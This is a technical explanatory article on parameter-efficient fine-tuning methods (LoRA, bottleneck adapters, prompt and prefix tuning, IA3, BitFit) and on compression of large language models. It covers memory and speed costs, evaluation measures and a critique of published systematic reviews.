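# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and compression of large language models: methods, reviews and trade-offs

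## Weights, fine-tuning and what a model costs to run

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions of learned numbers called weights or parameters. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) and compression are two families of methods for changing a model after its developer has trained it. PEFT teaches the model something new by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. Compression makes the model smaller or faster with as little loss of ability as possible. Engineers often use both on the same model.

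### What the weights do

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that researchers in this field commonly use for experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through a stack of 32 layers. Nearly all the arithmetic in a layer consists of multiplying a vector x by a grid of weights W to get a new vector, y = Wx. Each entry of y is the sum of all the entries of x, each multiplied by a weight from W.

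Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and each of its layers has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. A fourth matrix maps the average back to the common format. This is how the vector for "it" can pick up information from the vector for "bridge" earlier in a sentence.

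The feed-forward part then treats each token separately. Its matrices widen the vector (to 14,336 entries in Llama-3.1-8B), a non-linear function damps some of the entries, and a last matrix narrows the vector again. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, points out that most of the weights are in this part. In Llama-3.1-8B the feed-forward matrices hold about 5.6 billion of the 8.03 billion weights and the attention matrices about 1.3 billion. The remaining billion or so are in two large tables, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A method that changes only the attention matrices therefore works on about a sixth of the weights.

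### Pretraining, fine-tuning and compression

Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token. The program then computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Pretraining repeats this over tens of trillions of tokens for the leading models, according to Thinking Machines. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, narrower set of text, such as worked maths problems or examples of a model following instructions. The base model is the model that someone adapts or compresses, even if its developer has already fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

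Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues trace the practice of pretraining once and fine-tuning for each task back to models such as BERT in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). BERT had about 330 million weights, and at that size full fine-tuning took few resources. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and fully fine-tuning it takes more than two terabytes of memory. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of that memory use by freezing the base model and training a small set of parameters, called an adapter, which the user can store as a separate file.

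Compression is used when a finished model is too big or too slow to run. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Large Language Models*, sort the methods into four groups. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning removes weights, low-rank factorisation replaces a large matrix with smaller ones, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. They say all four aim to reduce both the size of the model and the amount of arithmetic it needs. In practice, a method often reduces one more than the other.

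### Memory for eight billion weights

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the usual format for running a model. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 4 GB.

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory, because the training program stores several numbers for every weight. The weights take 16 GB, and their gradients take another 16 GB at 16 bits. Adam, the most common optimiser, also keeps two running averages (moments) for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It normally stores both at 32 bits, which adds 64 GB. The total is about 96 GB, six times the memory needed for the weights alone.

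Published memory figures for the same job differ, usually because they count different things. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, include an extra 32-bit "master" copy of the weights, which the optimiser updates so that tiny changes are not lost to rounding. This copy adds 32 GB, bringing their estimate for an 8-billion-weight model to over 128 GB. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that only some set-ups keep it, so 96 GB and 128 GB are both reasonable figures. Neither includes the activations, the intermediate results kept in memory until the gradients have been computed. Their size depends on the length of the texts and how many are processed at once.

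According to Yang and Wen, high-end graphics cards (GPUs) for a single machine have 24 to 96 GB of memory, so full fine-tuning of even this modest model does not fit on most of them. Yang and Wen work around this by keeping a few layers at a time on the card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. PEFT instead saves memory by not storing gradients and moments for the frozen weights. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, from FinLoRA, a project that adapts language models to financial text, lists about 31 GB for training a small adapter on a 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B and 8 to 9 GB when the frozen base model is at 4 bits.

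### Four costs that people confuse

A method said to make a model "cheaper" might reduce the memory needed for training, the memory needed for serving (running the model for users), the model's response time, or the disk space used by each customised version. A method can improve one of these without improving the others.

Serving a model takes memory for its weights and for a cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it generates text. The cache grows with the length and number of conversations, and shrinking the weights does not shrink it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 16-bit cache takes roughly 1 GB per 8,000 tokens, which helps explain why NVIDIA gives 16 GB as the minimum for serving the model at 16 bits but recommends 33 GB.

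Speed depends on how fast the hardware can read the weights as well as on how fast it can multiply. Eric Schreiber, of the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that each new token requires a pass through all the weights with little computation per byte, so reading usually limits the speed. According to the blog post *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a model of the 7-billion class uses about 7.1 billion weights in its multiplications, which at 16 bits means reading 14.2 GB for every token. A card that reads 1,000 GB per second could then give a single user at most 70 tokens per second, and at 4 bits the limit would be four times higher. With many users at once, arithmetic may become the bottleneck instead, because one pass over the weights can serve all of them. Speed is therefore usually measured both as latency, how long one user waits, and as throughput, how many tokens the machine produces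 per second for all users.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, measured several of these costs on compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Its sizes appear to be in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones, so the original model is listed at just under 15 GB instead of 16.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Size on disk | GPU memory in use | Throughput (tokens per second) | Latency |
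|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 41,498 | 955 ms |
| Two of every four weights set to zero (Wanda) | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 71,194 | 588 ms |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 5.40 GB | 10.53 GB | 38,150 | 661 ms |
| 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | 8.50 GB | 20.30 GB | 55,109 | 717 ms |

The pruned model is 70% faster, but its file is the same size as the original's because zeros take up as much space as other numbers unless the software uses a special format. The 4-bit model needs half the memory and answers sooner, but its total throughput is slightly lower than the original's. Its file is also larger than a simple calculation would suggest, most likely because the tools leave the two token tables at 16 bits. The 8-bit model's file is little more than half the size of the original's, but the model occupied the same GPU memory in this test, so disk size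 is a poor guide to how much memory a server will need.

PEFT saves storage when a company needs many versions of a model. The small adapter listed in FinLoRA has 2.36 million parameters, which take up under 5 MB at 16 bits. A company that keeps a separate version for each of 500 customers would need 8 TB for fully fine-tuned copies, compared with 16 GB for one base model and about 2.4 GB for all the adapters. Thinking Machines says one server can also hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for different versions in the same batch. But the base model is as large as before, so an adapter alone does not make replies faster or let the model fit on a GPU with less memory.

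### Measuring what a model keeps

The savings are easy to measure. The losses are harder, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of measure.

Task accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. It is the measure closest to what users care about, but it is noisy on small tests. A model that gets 70% on 1,000 questions could easily score a point or two higher or lower on another 1,000 of the same kind.

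To compare losses across tests, researchers often report the percentage of the original score that a changed model retains. Von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's accuracy by the base model's on each test, average these ratios and multiply by 100, so 100 means no loss. After they pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5% on GSM8K (school maths problems) and from 30.2% to 7.6% on MATH-500 (competition problems), so the model retained about 25% on each. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, or 70% retained, which gives an average of 40 across the three tests.

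That 70% is an illusion. GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and the pruned model is no better than that. Von Rad and colleagues themselves put the apparent robustness down to the multiple-choice format. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, remove the effect by subtracting the guessing score κ from both accuracies before they divide:

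$$c = \frac{a_{\text{compressed}} - \kappa}{a_{\text{original}} - \kappa}$$

Corrected for chance, the retained score on GPQA-Diamond is (23.3 − 25) / (33.3 − 25), or about −0.2, so none of the small original margin above chance remains. Without this correction, retained scores overstate how much ability is left on any test with few answer options.

Log loss is computed from text alone, without test questions. At each position in the text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The model's log loss on a text is the average over all tokens, measured in nats. Papers also call it cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood (NLL).

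Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has at each token. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 7.22 for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on encyclopedia text, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Comparing perplexity between models that split text into tokens differently is not very informative, so careful studies report the change within one model.

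That change also serves as a measure of forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, fine-tune models on maths or code and then measure how much this changes the log loss on FineWiki, a set of general encyclopedia text. A rise of 0.05 nats means that perplexity on that text went up by about 5%. The measure takes little compute, and it is sensitive and can separate two adapters that score the same on the maths test. But it is an average over general text, so it can miss a great deal.

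Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text are digits in the answers to sums, and the original model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. Compression lowers that probability to 0.1 and leaves every other prediction unchanged. The chance of writing a four-digit answer correctly falls from 66% to 0.01%. The loss on each digit rises by 2.2 nats, but the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.044. This raises a perplexity of 7.00 to 7.31, a change most readers of a results table would overlook.

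Perplexity can miss changes that compression makes to a model's abilities. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, saw no significant change in perplexity until they had compressed their models by 45–60%, although the models' abilities had already shifted. Ye and colleagues tested 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on financial tasks. The GPTQ version had a better perplexity than the AWQ version (7.49 against 7.62) but a worse average on questions that mostly need calculation (57.2% against 61.0%). The uncompressed model averaged 62.7% on those questions. On simpler classification tasks, perplexity ranked all six compression methods in the right order, and the worst-damaged model had a clearly higher perplexity, at 18.17. Perplexity failed on the calculation questions and between closely matched methods, which is the comparison people most often use it for.

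One remedy is to compute log loss separately for each skill. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) does so for maths, code and questions that require combining several facts, counting only the tokens of the reference answer, not the question. Poor predictions of the digits in the example above would then no longer be masked by the surrounding prose. Even then, a good log loss shows only that the model gives each token of the right answer a high probability when it is shown the preceding ones. This is easier than producing the whole answer unaided, and the study evaluates task accuracy separately.

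## What the published reviews cover and how they were made

Most papers on PEFT and compression introduce a new method, which its inventors test themselves. Engineers who want a more independent comparison of methods turn to reviews. A review's usefulness to them depends on how its papers were chosen and what was recorded from each one.

In a systematic review, researchers record where they searched, which search terms they used, which papers they kept and what information they took from them, so that another team can repeat and check the work. In a narrative survey, the authors choose the papers they think matter and explain them. Such surveys are good for learning how methods work, but a reader can't tell which results the authors left out. A few reviewers also run their own experiments.

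### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for code

Haque, Afrin and Mastropolao (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Code Models*, reviewed PEFT for models that write or analyse code. They followed the guidelines of Barbara Kitchenham, who adapted systematic reviewing from medicine to software engineering. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Google Scholar for papers published from 2019 to early 2025, combining the names of PEFT methods with those of 23 software engineering tasks.

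The search returned 1,146 records. The first author screened them for relevance, and the team kept only papers from leading conferences and journals, which left 26. Two authors then read these independently. They disagreed about four but kept them after discussion. The team could not access one paper and added two preprints cited by other papers on the list, for a total of 27. The abstract describes all 27 as peer-reviewed, although two were preprints. The latest version covers 28 papers and 19 tasks.

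Thirteen of the 27 papers were about code summarisation (describing in words what code does) and nine were about generating code. LoRA, which adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix, was the most common method. Most studies that reported a LoRA configuration used ranks of 32 or less and trained under 4% of the model's parameters. One used ranks of 256 and 512 for code generation and trained up to 74% of the parameters.

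Haque and colleagues could compare PEFT with full fine-tuning in only 17 of the 27 papers. The other ten had no fully fine-tuned version of the same base model, and 29% of papers still lack one in the latest version of the review. For each of the 17, the reviewers recorded whether the best-performing PEFT method was better than full fine-tuning, worse or about the same, but not the size of the difference.

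About 75% of the entries improved on full fine-tuning in tasks where the model produces code or text, and about 60% did in tasks such as searching code or detecting defects. These shares come from only 11 and 10 entries, and in the latest version they are 72% and 62%. Haque and colleagues conclude that PEFT performs on par with full fine-tuning while training far fewer parameters, and that the best PEFT methods sometimes do slightly better.

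"On par" seems a fair reading of this evidence, but "better" does not follow from it. Suppose a study tests three PEFT methods that are all as good as full fine-tuning, so that the four scores differ only by luck. Each of the four is equally likely to score highest, so the top score will come from a PEFT method in three out of four such studies. With two PEFT methods this will happen in two out of three studies, and with one in half of them. The reported shares are therefore roughly what one would expect if PEFT and full fine-tuning were equally good. Some studies may have found real gains, but these cannot be distinguished from luck when only the direction of each difference is recorded and not its size.

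The shares for efficiency, by contrast, are misleadingly low. Just over half of the entries for generative tasks, and half of the others, showed savings in training time or memory, but many studies measured neither. All but one of the studies that measured either found savings. The exception, a study of code generation, reported a slight loss.

Results also varied by task. Code translation (from Java to C#, for example) got worse with PEFT in three studies. Haque and colleagues suggest that translation depends on a close match between whole sequences in two languages, which a small set of trained parameters may not capture. Two other studies reported gains on translation from prompt tuning, although at least one of them also tested ordinary written prompts, which have no trainable parameters. Detection of duplicated code improved in two studies, got worse in two and stayed the same in one.

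The papers' choice of models also limits the review. CodeT5, released in 2021, was the most common base model and appeared in eight of the papers. Only 11 papers used decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama and most current chat models. The evidence sometimes looks larger than it is because the review counts each use of a method on a task as a "study". For example, it counts 35 studies of LoRA but covers only 27 papers.

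### Compression of language models

For *A Systematic Review on Language Model Compression*, Mesquita and Oliveira framed their questions with PICO, a scheme from medicine that specifies the population (here, language models), the intervention (a compression method), the comparison (usually the uncompressed model) and the outcomes. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Scopus, SpringerLink, arXiv and Google Scholar for papers from 2018 to January 2025 that tested compression on models with at least 100 million weights.

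The review started with 1,371 records, removed 251 duplicates, rejected 818 on title and abstract and another 272 after reading the full text, and kept 30. Two reviewers made these decisions independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Its criteria require peer review, but its search also allowed "selected high-impact preprints".

They then gave every paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of eight questions.

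| Topic | What earns a full mark | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against efficiency | A clear balance between the two across several tasks | 1.00 |
| Robustness | An explicit test of robustness, or a way to improve it | 0.53 |
| Hardware | Evidence of efficiency on limited or varied hardware | 0.90 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | A direct test of whether the model keeps them | 0.57 |
| Combined methods | A design with several stages and a demonstrated benefit | 0.77 |
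| Model architecture | Analysis of how a model's structure affects compression | 0.90 |
| Measures beyond accuracy | Latency, throughput, memory and energy | 1.00 |
| Industrial use | Validation in industry or in large-scale serving | 0.57 |

These marks measure how thoroughly a paper tested its method, not how well the method worked. QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a 4-bit base model, got the highest total, 7.5 out of 8, because its paper covered many topics. That total doesn't mean QLoRA loses less accuracy than other methods.

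The low averages are the most useful result, and even they overstate how thoroughly the models were tested. A half mark for robustness means that the researchers ran only standard tests, without stress tests such as misleading inputs or unfamiliar kinds of text. Twenty-eight of the 30 papers got a half mark, and only LoftQ and LLM-QAT got a full one. In 25 papers, the researchers inferred from general benchmarks that the model had kept its knowledge and reasoning abilities.

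Other marks are less reliable. All 30 papers got full marks for measures beyond accuracy, a mark that should require energy figures, yet Mesquita and Oliveira write that studies often do not quantify energy savings. LLM-Pruner, EfficientQAT and RPTQ got the same marks on all eight questions, but LLM-Pruner has a total of 6.0 and a quality rating of "High", while the other two have 5.5 and "Mid". The reviewers say they used ChatGPT to help prepare the tables. These problems do not affect the finding about robustness, but small differences between the totals mean little.

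Mesquita and Oliveira conclude that quantisation consistently outperforms pruning, but their evidence is thin. Only five of the 30 papers are mainly about pruning, and none is mainly about distillation. The article has no table of accuracy, memory or speed that a reader could use to check the claim. It would be safer to say that researchers have studied quantisation the most.

### Narrower systematic reviews

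Some systematic reviews are narrower. *Real-Time and Offline Large Language Models on Edge Devices* (Dinçer and Kilimci, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) covers running models on phones and other small devices, where compression is one option alongside faster hardware. Dinçer and Kilimci found 49 studies through a structured search and analysed 40 of them in depth. *Addressing Activation Outliers in LLMs* (Czako, Kertesz and Szenasi, 2025) reviews methods that quantise activations as well as weights. Quantising activations is difficult because a few are far larger than the rest, and a format with few bits has trouble representing both the large and the ordinary values.

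*Aggregating empirical evidence from data strategies studies* (2026) comes closest to combining results formally. It covers how quantisation affects the correctness and resource use of deep-learning systems, including those that are not language models, and includes only six primary studies.

### The large surveys and their categories

The narrative surveys cover far more methods than the systematic reviews. For PEFT, the usual starting point is *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models*, a 2024 survey by Zeyu Han and colleagues, which sorts the methods into four classes. Haque and colleagues use the same four classes.

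Additive methods freeze the whole base model and insert new parameters, such as small extra layers or trained prompts. Selective methods train some of the existing weights and freeze the others. Haque and colleagues write this as a normal training step with a switch:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \eta \, m_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here θᵢ is one weight, η is the learning rate, the last factor is the gradient of the loss L, and mᵢ is 1 if the method trains that weight and 0 otherwise. BitFit, for example, trains little more than the bias terms, which are constants that the model adds after a multiplication. Reparameterised methods, of which LoRA is the main example, express the change to a large weight matrix through a much smaller set of numbers. Hybrid methods combine several of these approaches. *PEFT A2Z* (2025), a later survey that also covers vision models, adds a fifth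 class of "unified" methods.

For compression, *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (2023) became a standard reference after the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) published a revised version in November 2024. It is now mainly useful as history. The 2023 version listed only one low-rank factorisation method, TensorGPT, but already had more than twenty entries for quantisation. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) explains well how compression changed as models grew. Smaller models were usually retrained after compression to recover lost performance. Retraining large models takes so much computation that researchers began looking for pruning and quantisation methods that work without it.

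Some of the later surveys are specialised. *A survey of low-bit large language models* (2025) covers only quantisation, including number formats and the software that supports them. *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* focuses on mobile and edge devices. *Towards efficient language giants* (2026) covers compression and more efficient designs for transformer components, such as attention, and suggests ways to combine the two. *Compression Trinity* (2026) examines pruning, quantisation and low-rank approximation, and how they work together.

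| Survey | Main classes of compression |
|---|---|
| *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* | Pruning, quantisation, distillation, low-rank factorisation |
| *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* | Quantisation, pruning, distillation, compact architecture design, dynamic networks |
| *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* | Distillation, quantisation, pruning |
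| *Towards efficient language giants* | Quantisation, pruning, distillation, approximation, parameter sharing |
| *Compression Trinity* | Sparsity (pruning), quantisation, low-rank approximation |

Compact architecture design makes a model smaller or less computationally demanding from the start, and dynamic networks do less computation on inputs that need less. Neither compresses an existing model, at least not in the sense that pruning does. Parameter sharing uses the same weights in several places. Pruning and quantisation are the only classes that all five surveys share. Low-rank factorisation is a main class in two of them, probably falls under "approximation" in a third, and is not a main class in the other two.

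### One method in several classes

The categories overlap, and LoRA fits two of them. It freezes the base model and trains new matrices, which fits the definition of an additive method. But those matrices describe a change to an existing weight matrix and can be added into it after training, so most surveys call LoRA reparameterised. Haque and colleagues list it among "three additive" methods when they describe the MAM adapter, then class it as reparameterised a few paragraphs later. They put the MAM adapter in both their additive and hybrid classes. They class Telly-K, which freezes a model's lower layers and trains the upper ones, as selective in their background section and as "hybrid/others" in their results.

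Haque and colleagues classify QLoRA as a PEFT method, while Mesquita and Oliveira classify it as a compression method. Both classifications are defensible, because QLoRA quantises the base model and then trains an adapter. But anyone who combines the evidence from the two reviews will count QLoRA's results towards both fine-tuning and compression.

*Compression Trinity* goes further and describes low-rank adaptation as splitting weight matrices into smaller factors, which reduces the number of parameters. This is low-rank factorisation, whereas LoRA keeps the original matrix at full size and so does not make the model smaller. The confusion is understandable, since the same passage cites newer methods (LQ-LoRA, SLiM and SLoPe) that use low-rank matrices for both factorisation and adaptation. For someone choosing a method, it is more useful to know whether the original matrix remains at the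 end than how a survey classifies the method.

### What the reviews leave out

The two main systematic reviews are by Haque and colleagues, who count how many results went in each direction, and by Mesquita and Oliveira, who score how thoroughly papers tested their methods. Neither review calculates an average effect, so they don't show how many points of accuracy a model loses with a typical method.

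The reviews contain almost nothing on safety and fairness. Haque and colleagues recorded task performance, training time and memory. Mesquita and Oliveira mention fairness as an open problem, but none of their eight questions is about it, or about whether a compressed model still declines harmful requests. Their question on robustness does include resistance to adversarial inputs. *PEFT A2Z* presents PEFT as helping with "more responsible AI deployment", but training few parameters does not by itself make a method safer. Evidence on these subjects has to come from individual studies.

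Reviews also tend to treat fine-tuning and compression as separate subjects. Wan and colleagues' survey of efficient language models covers both, but in different parts. Two of the papers that Haque and colleagues reviewed used QLoRA, and two of the three reviewers had co-written one of those papers. Hu and Wang (2026), in *A study and formal framework of the composability of LLM compression techniques*, examine combinations of pruning, quantisation, distillation and low-rank approximation, and suggest that combining them may be essential for high compression with good performance. None of these reviews sets out to establish whether compressing a fine-tuned model removes what the fine-tuning added.

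Many of the tests the reviews rely on are old. Several of the code studies used BigCloneBench, from 2014, or CodeSearchNet and Devign, both from 2019. Mesquita and Oliveira name GLUE (2018) and MMLU (2020) as typical tests for compressed models. These tests mostly require a label, a choice between a few answers or a short description, so they show little about whether a model can still work through a long problem after compression. Both reviews also stopped collecting papers in early 2025, so they miss nearly two years of newer models and methods.

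### Why copied results cannot be averaged

Narrative surveys often include tables of scores copied from the papers they describe. Averaging these scores or using them to rank methods can be misleading, because the papers may have tested different models. Suppose method A lowered a strong model's accuracy from 70% to 66% in one paper, and method B lowered a weaker model's from 50% to 49% in another. A's final score is 17 points higher, although its drop in accuracy was four times as large.

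Comparing each changed model with its own starting point fixes that problem but leaves others. The loss in performance depends heavily on the test, so a paper that used only multiple-choice questions could report a much smaller loss than one that used maths problems. The code studies use measures that don't share a scale, so a gain in one can't be converted into a gain in the other. BLEU measures how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a program passes its tests.

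Researchers in medicine combine studies by giving more weight to the more precise ones:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i d_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / s_i^2}$$

Here dᵢ is the difference found in study i, such as PEFT accuracy minus full fine-tuning accuracy, and sᵢ is its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. The formula makes sense only if every dᵢ measures a similar effect on the same scale and every paper gives sᵢ or enough detail to calculate it. Part of the standard error comes from the choice of test questions, and part comes from the random order of training examples. The second part can't be estimated if each model was trained only once.

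Experiments that test every method on the same models and data avoid most of these problems. Haque and colleagues describe one by Lialin and colleagues, who compared 14 PEFT methods and their variants on five datasets with models of 0.7, 3 and 11 billion weights, and also measured GPU memory and throughput. Von Rad and colleagues ran a similar comparison of pruning, quantisation and distillation. Such experiments cover a narrower range of models, however, and a method that does well on an 11-billion-weight model may rank differently on a much larger one.

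## Bottleneck adapters, trained prompts and scaling vectors

LoRA is the default PEFT method, and the main alternatives are additive and selective methods. These alternatives differ in how much computation they add at inference. That depends largely on whether an engineer can merge the adapter into the base model's weights, leaving an ordinary model of the original size.

### Bottleneck adapters

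Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, froze BERT and inserted two small modules into each of its layers, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each module takes the vector h that the part has just produced and computes

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

The first matrix, W_down, narrows the input vector h from d entries to m (the bottleneck). The module then applies a non-linear function σ, widens the result back to d entries with W_up, and adds it to h to produce the output h′. Both matrices start close to zero, so at first h′ is almost equal to h and the model behaves much as it did before. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the modules initially changed h too much.

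With bias terms, one adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, an adapter with m = 64 has 528,448 parameters. Two of them add about 1.06 million, or 0.5%, to a layer's 218 million.

On GLUE, a set of English language tests, BERT with adapters averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and the adapters for each test added parameters equal to only 3.6% of the model. Houlsby and colleagues got the 80.0 average by choosing the best adapter size, m, for each test. With m = 64 throughout, the average was 79.6. The best size seems to depend on the amount of training data. It was 256 for a test with 393,000 training examples and 8 for one with about 2,500.

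The non-linear function σ prevents engineers from merging the adapter into the model's weights. Without it, an adapter placed after a weight matrix W would turn Wx into (I + W_up W_down)Wx, and they could multiply the matrices once and store the result in place of W. Because of σ, the model has to run the adapter for every token. The extra arithmetic is small, but the steps run in sequence, which adds latency. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that runs the adapter alongside each part of the layer instead of after it.

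*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters with LoRA on a model that predicts brain activity. Adapters of about the same size as LoRA achieved 79% of LoRA's improvement over the frozen model, and adapters on the feed-forward part alone achieved 72% with half the parameters. Predicting brain activity is very different from ordinary language tasks, but the comparison is fairer than most because each method had its own tuned learning rate (the size of the training steps).

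### Trained prompts

Prompt tuning replaces the written instructions that people often put before a model's input with trained vectors, which can take any value and don't have to correspond to real words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained only these vectors and froze the whole model, including its token table. The number of trained parameters is the number of vectors times d, so five vectors for the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, come to 20,480 parameters.

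At that size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Smaller T5 models did worse than their fully fine-tuned versions, and the gap grew as the models shrank. Most of the smaller models needed about 20 vectors to do well, and they did better when the vectors were initialized as the embeddings of the answer labels. The largest model worked with a single vector and any of the initializations that Lester and colleagues tried.

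The match also depended on extra training. T5 had learned to fill in gaps in text, so Lester and colleagues first trained all its weights to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original training. Without this, some mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never learned to output a valid answer label. The extra training is done only once, and every later task can use the result. Most current chat models already continue text, so they don't need it.

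In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained, for every layer, key and value vectors that attention treats as if they came from earlier tokens. Training these vectors directly was unstable, so they trained a helper network to produce them, then discarded the network and kept its output. The network can be much larger than the prefix it produces. In one later test on Llama-3-8B, training a 32-position prefix involved 34 million parameters, but the finished prefix had only about 2.1 million.

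Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on GPT-2 for turning tables into sentences. With 0.1% of the model's parameters, it performed about as well as full fine-tuning and beat bottleneck adapters of the same size by an average of 4.1 BLEU points. It also outperformed full fine-tuning when there was little training data. On news summarisation, with a different model and about four times as many examples, it did worse than full fine-tuning. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 36.05 with 2% of the parameters and 35.05 with 0.1%, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning.

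P-tuning is closer to prompt tuning. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that trained input vectors let GPT models match BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. According to *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025), a helper network produces the vectors, which can be placed between written words as well as before them. Its successor, P-tuning v2, places trained vectors in every layer, which makes it very similar to prefix tuning.

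None of these methods changes a weight matrix, so there is nothing to merge. The trained vectors take up positions in the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. A hundred vectors would fill 5% of GPT-3's 2,048-token context but less than 0.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,000. The model also has to attend to them each time it generates a token. But requests for different tasks are easy to batch together, because the tasks differ only in their vectors.

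The evidence on small datasets is mixed. Li and Liang found that prefix tuning did well on them, but Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, could not get reasonable accuracy from prompt tuning with 20 to 70 examples per task. One possible reason for the difference is that prefix tuning acts on every layer, while prompt tuning acts only on the input. Li, Su and Collier also warn that prompt tuning is slow to converge and sensitive to the learning rate and initial values.

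### Scaling vectors

Liu, Tam and colleagues developed IA3 for those very small datasets. It multiplies activations by trained numbers, one for each entry. Each layer gets three vectors of these numbers: one for the keys, one for the values, and one for the widened vector inside the feed-forward part. For the keys, with trained vector l and weight matrix W, the calculation is

$$k = l \odot (Wx) = \big(\mathrm{diag}(l)\,W\big)\,x$$

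where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag(l) is a matrix with l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is the merged version. An engineer multiplies each row of W by its number once, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. In the feed-forward part, the same trick applies to the columns of the last matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B the keys and values have 1,024 entries each and the widened vector has 14,336, so IA3 trains 16,384 numbers per layer, or 0.0065% of the model's weights in all.

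Liu and colleagues reported that IA3 beat full fine-tuning on the T0 models, which are versions of T5 already fine-tuned on many tasks. Their complete recipe, T-Few, beat the previous best result on RAFT, a set of practical classification tasks, by six percentage points and was the first to beat the human baseline. T-Few's results were only partly due to IA3, because the recipe also included pretraining the IA3 vectors and adding two terms to the training loss. Those two terms raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 60.7% to 63.3%.

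IA3 has limited capacity. It can strengthen or weaken features that the model already computes, but it cannot combine them in new ways, and it has no size setting to increase when there is more data. In the brain-activity study, it achieved 62% of LoRA's improvement with 0.64% of LoRA's parameters.

### Training only the bias terms

BitFit trains a model's bias terms and freezes its weights, such as b and W respectively in y = Wx + b. It adds no parameters to a model that already has bias terms. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, applied it to BERT-large, where the bias terms are 0.08% of the parameters. It averaged 84.2 on GLUE's validation data, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning. The trained values replace the old ones, so there is no run-time overhead and nothing to merge.

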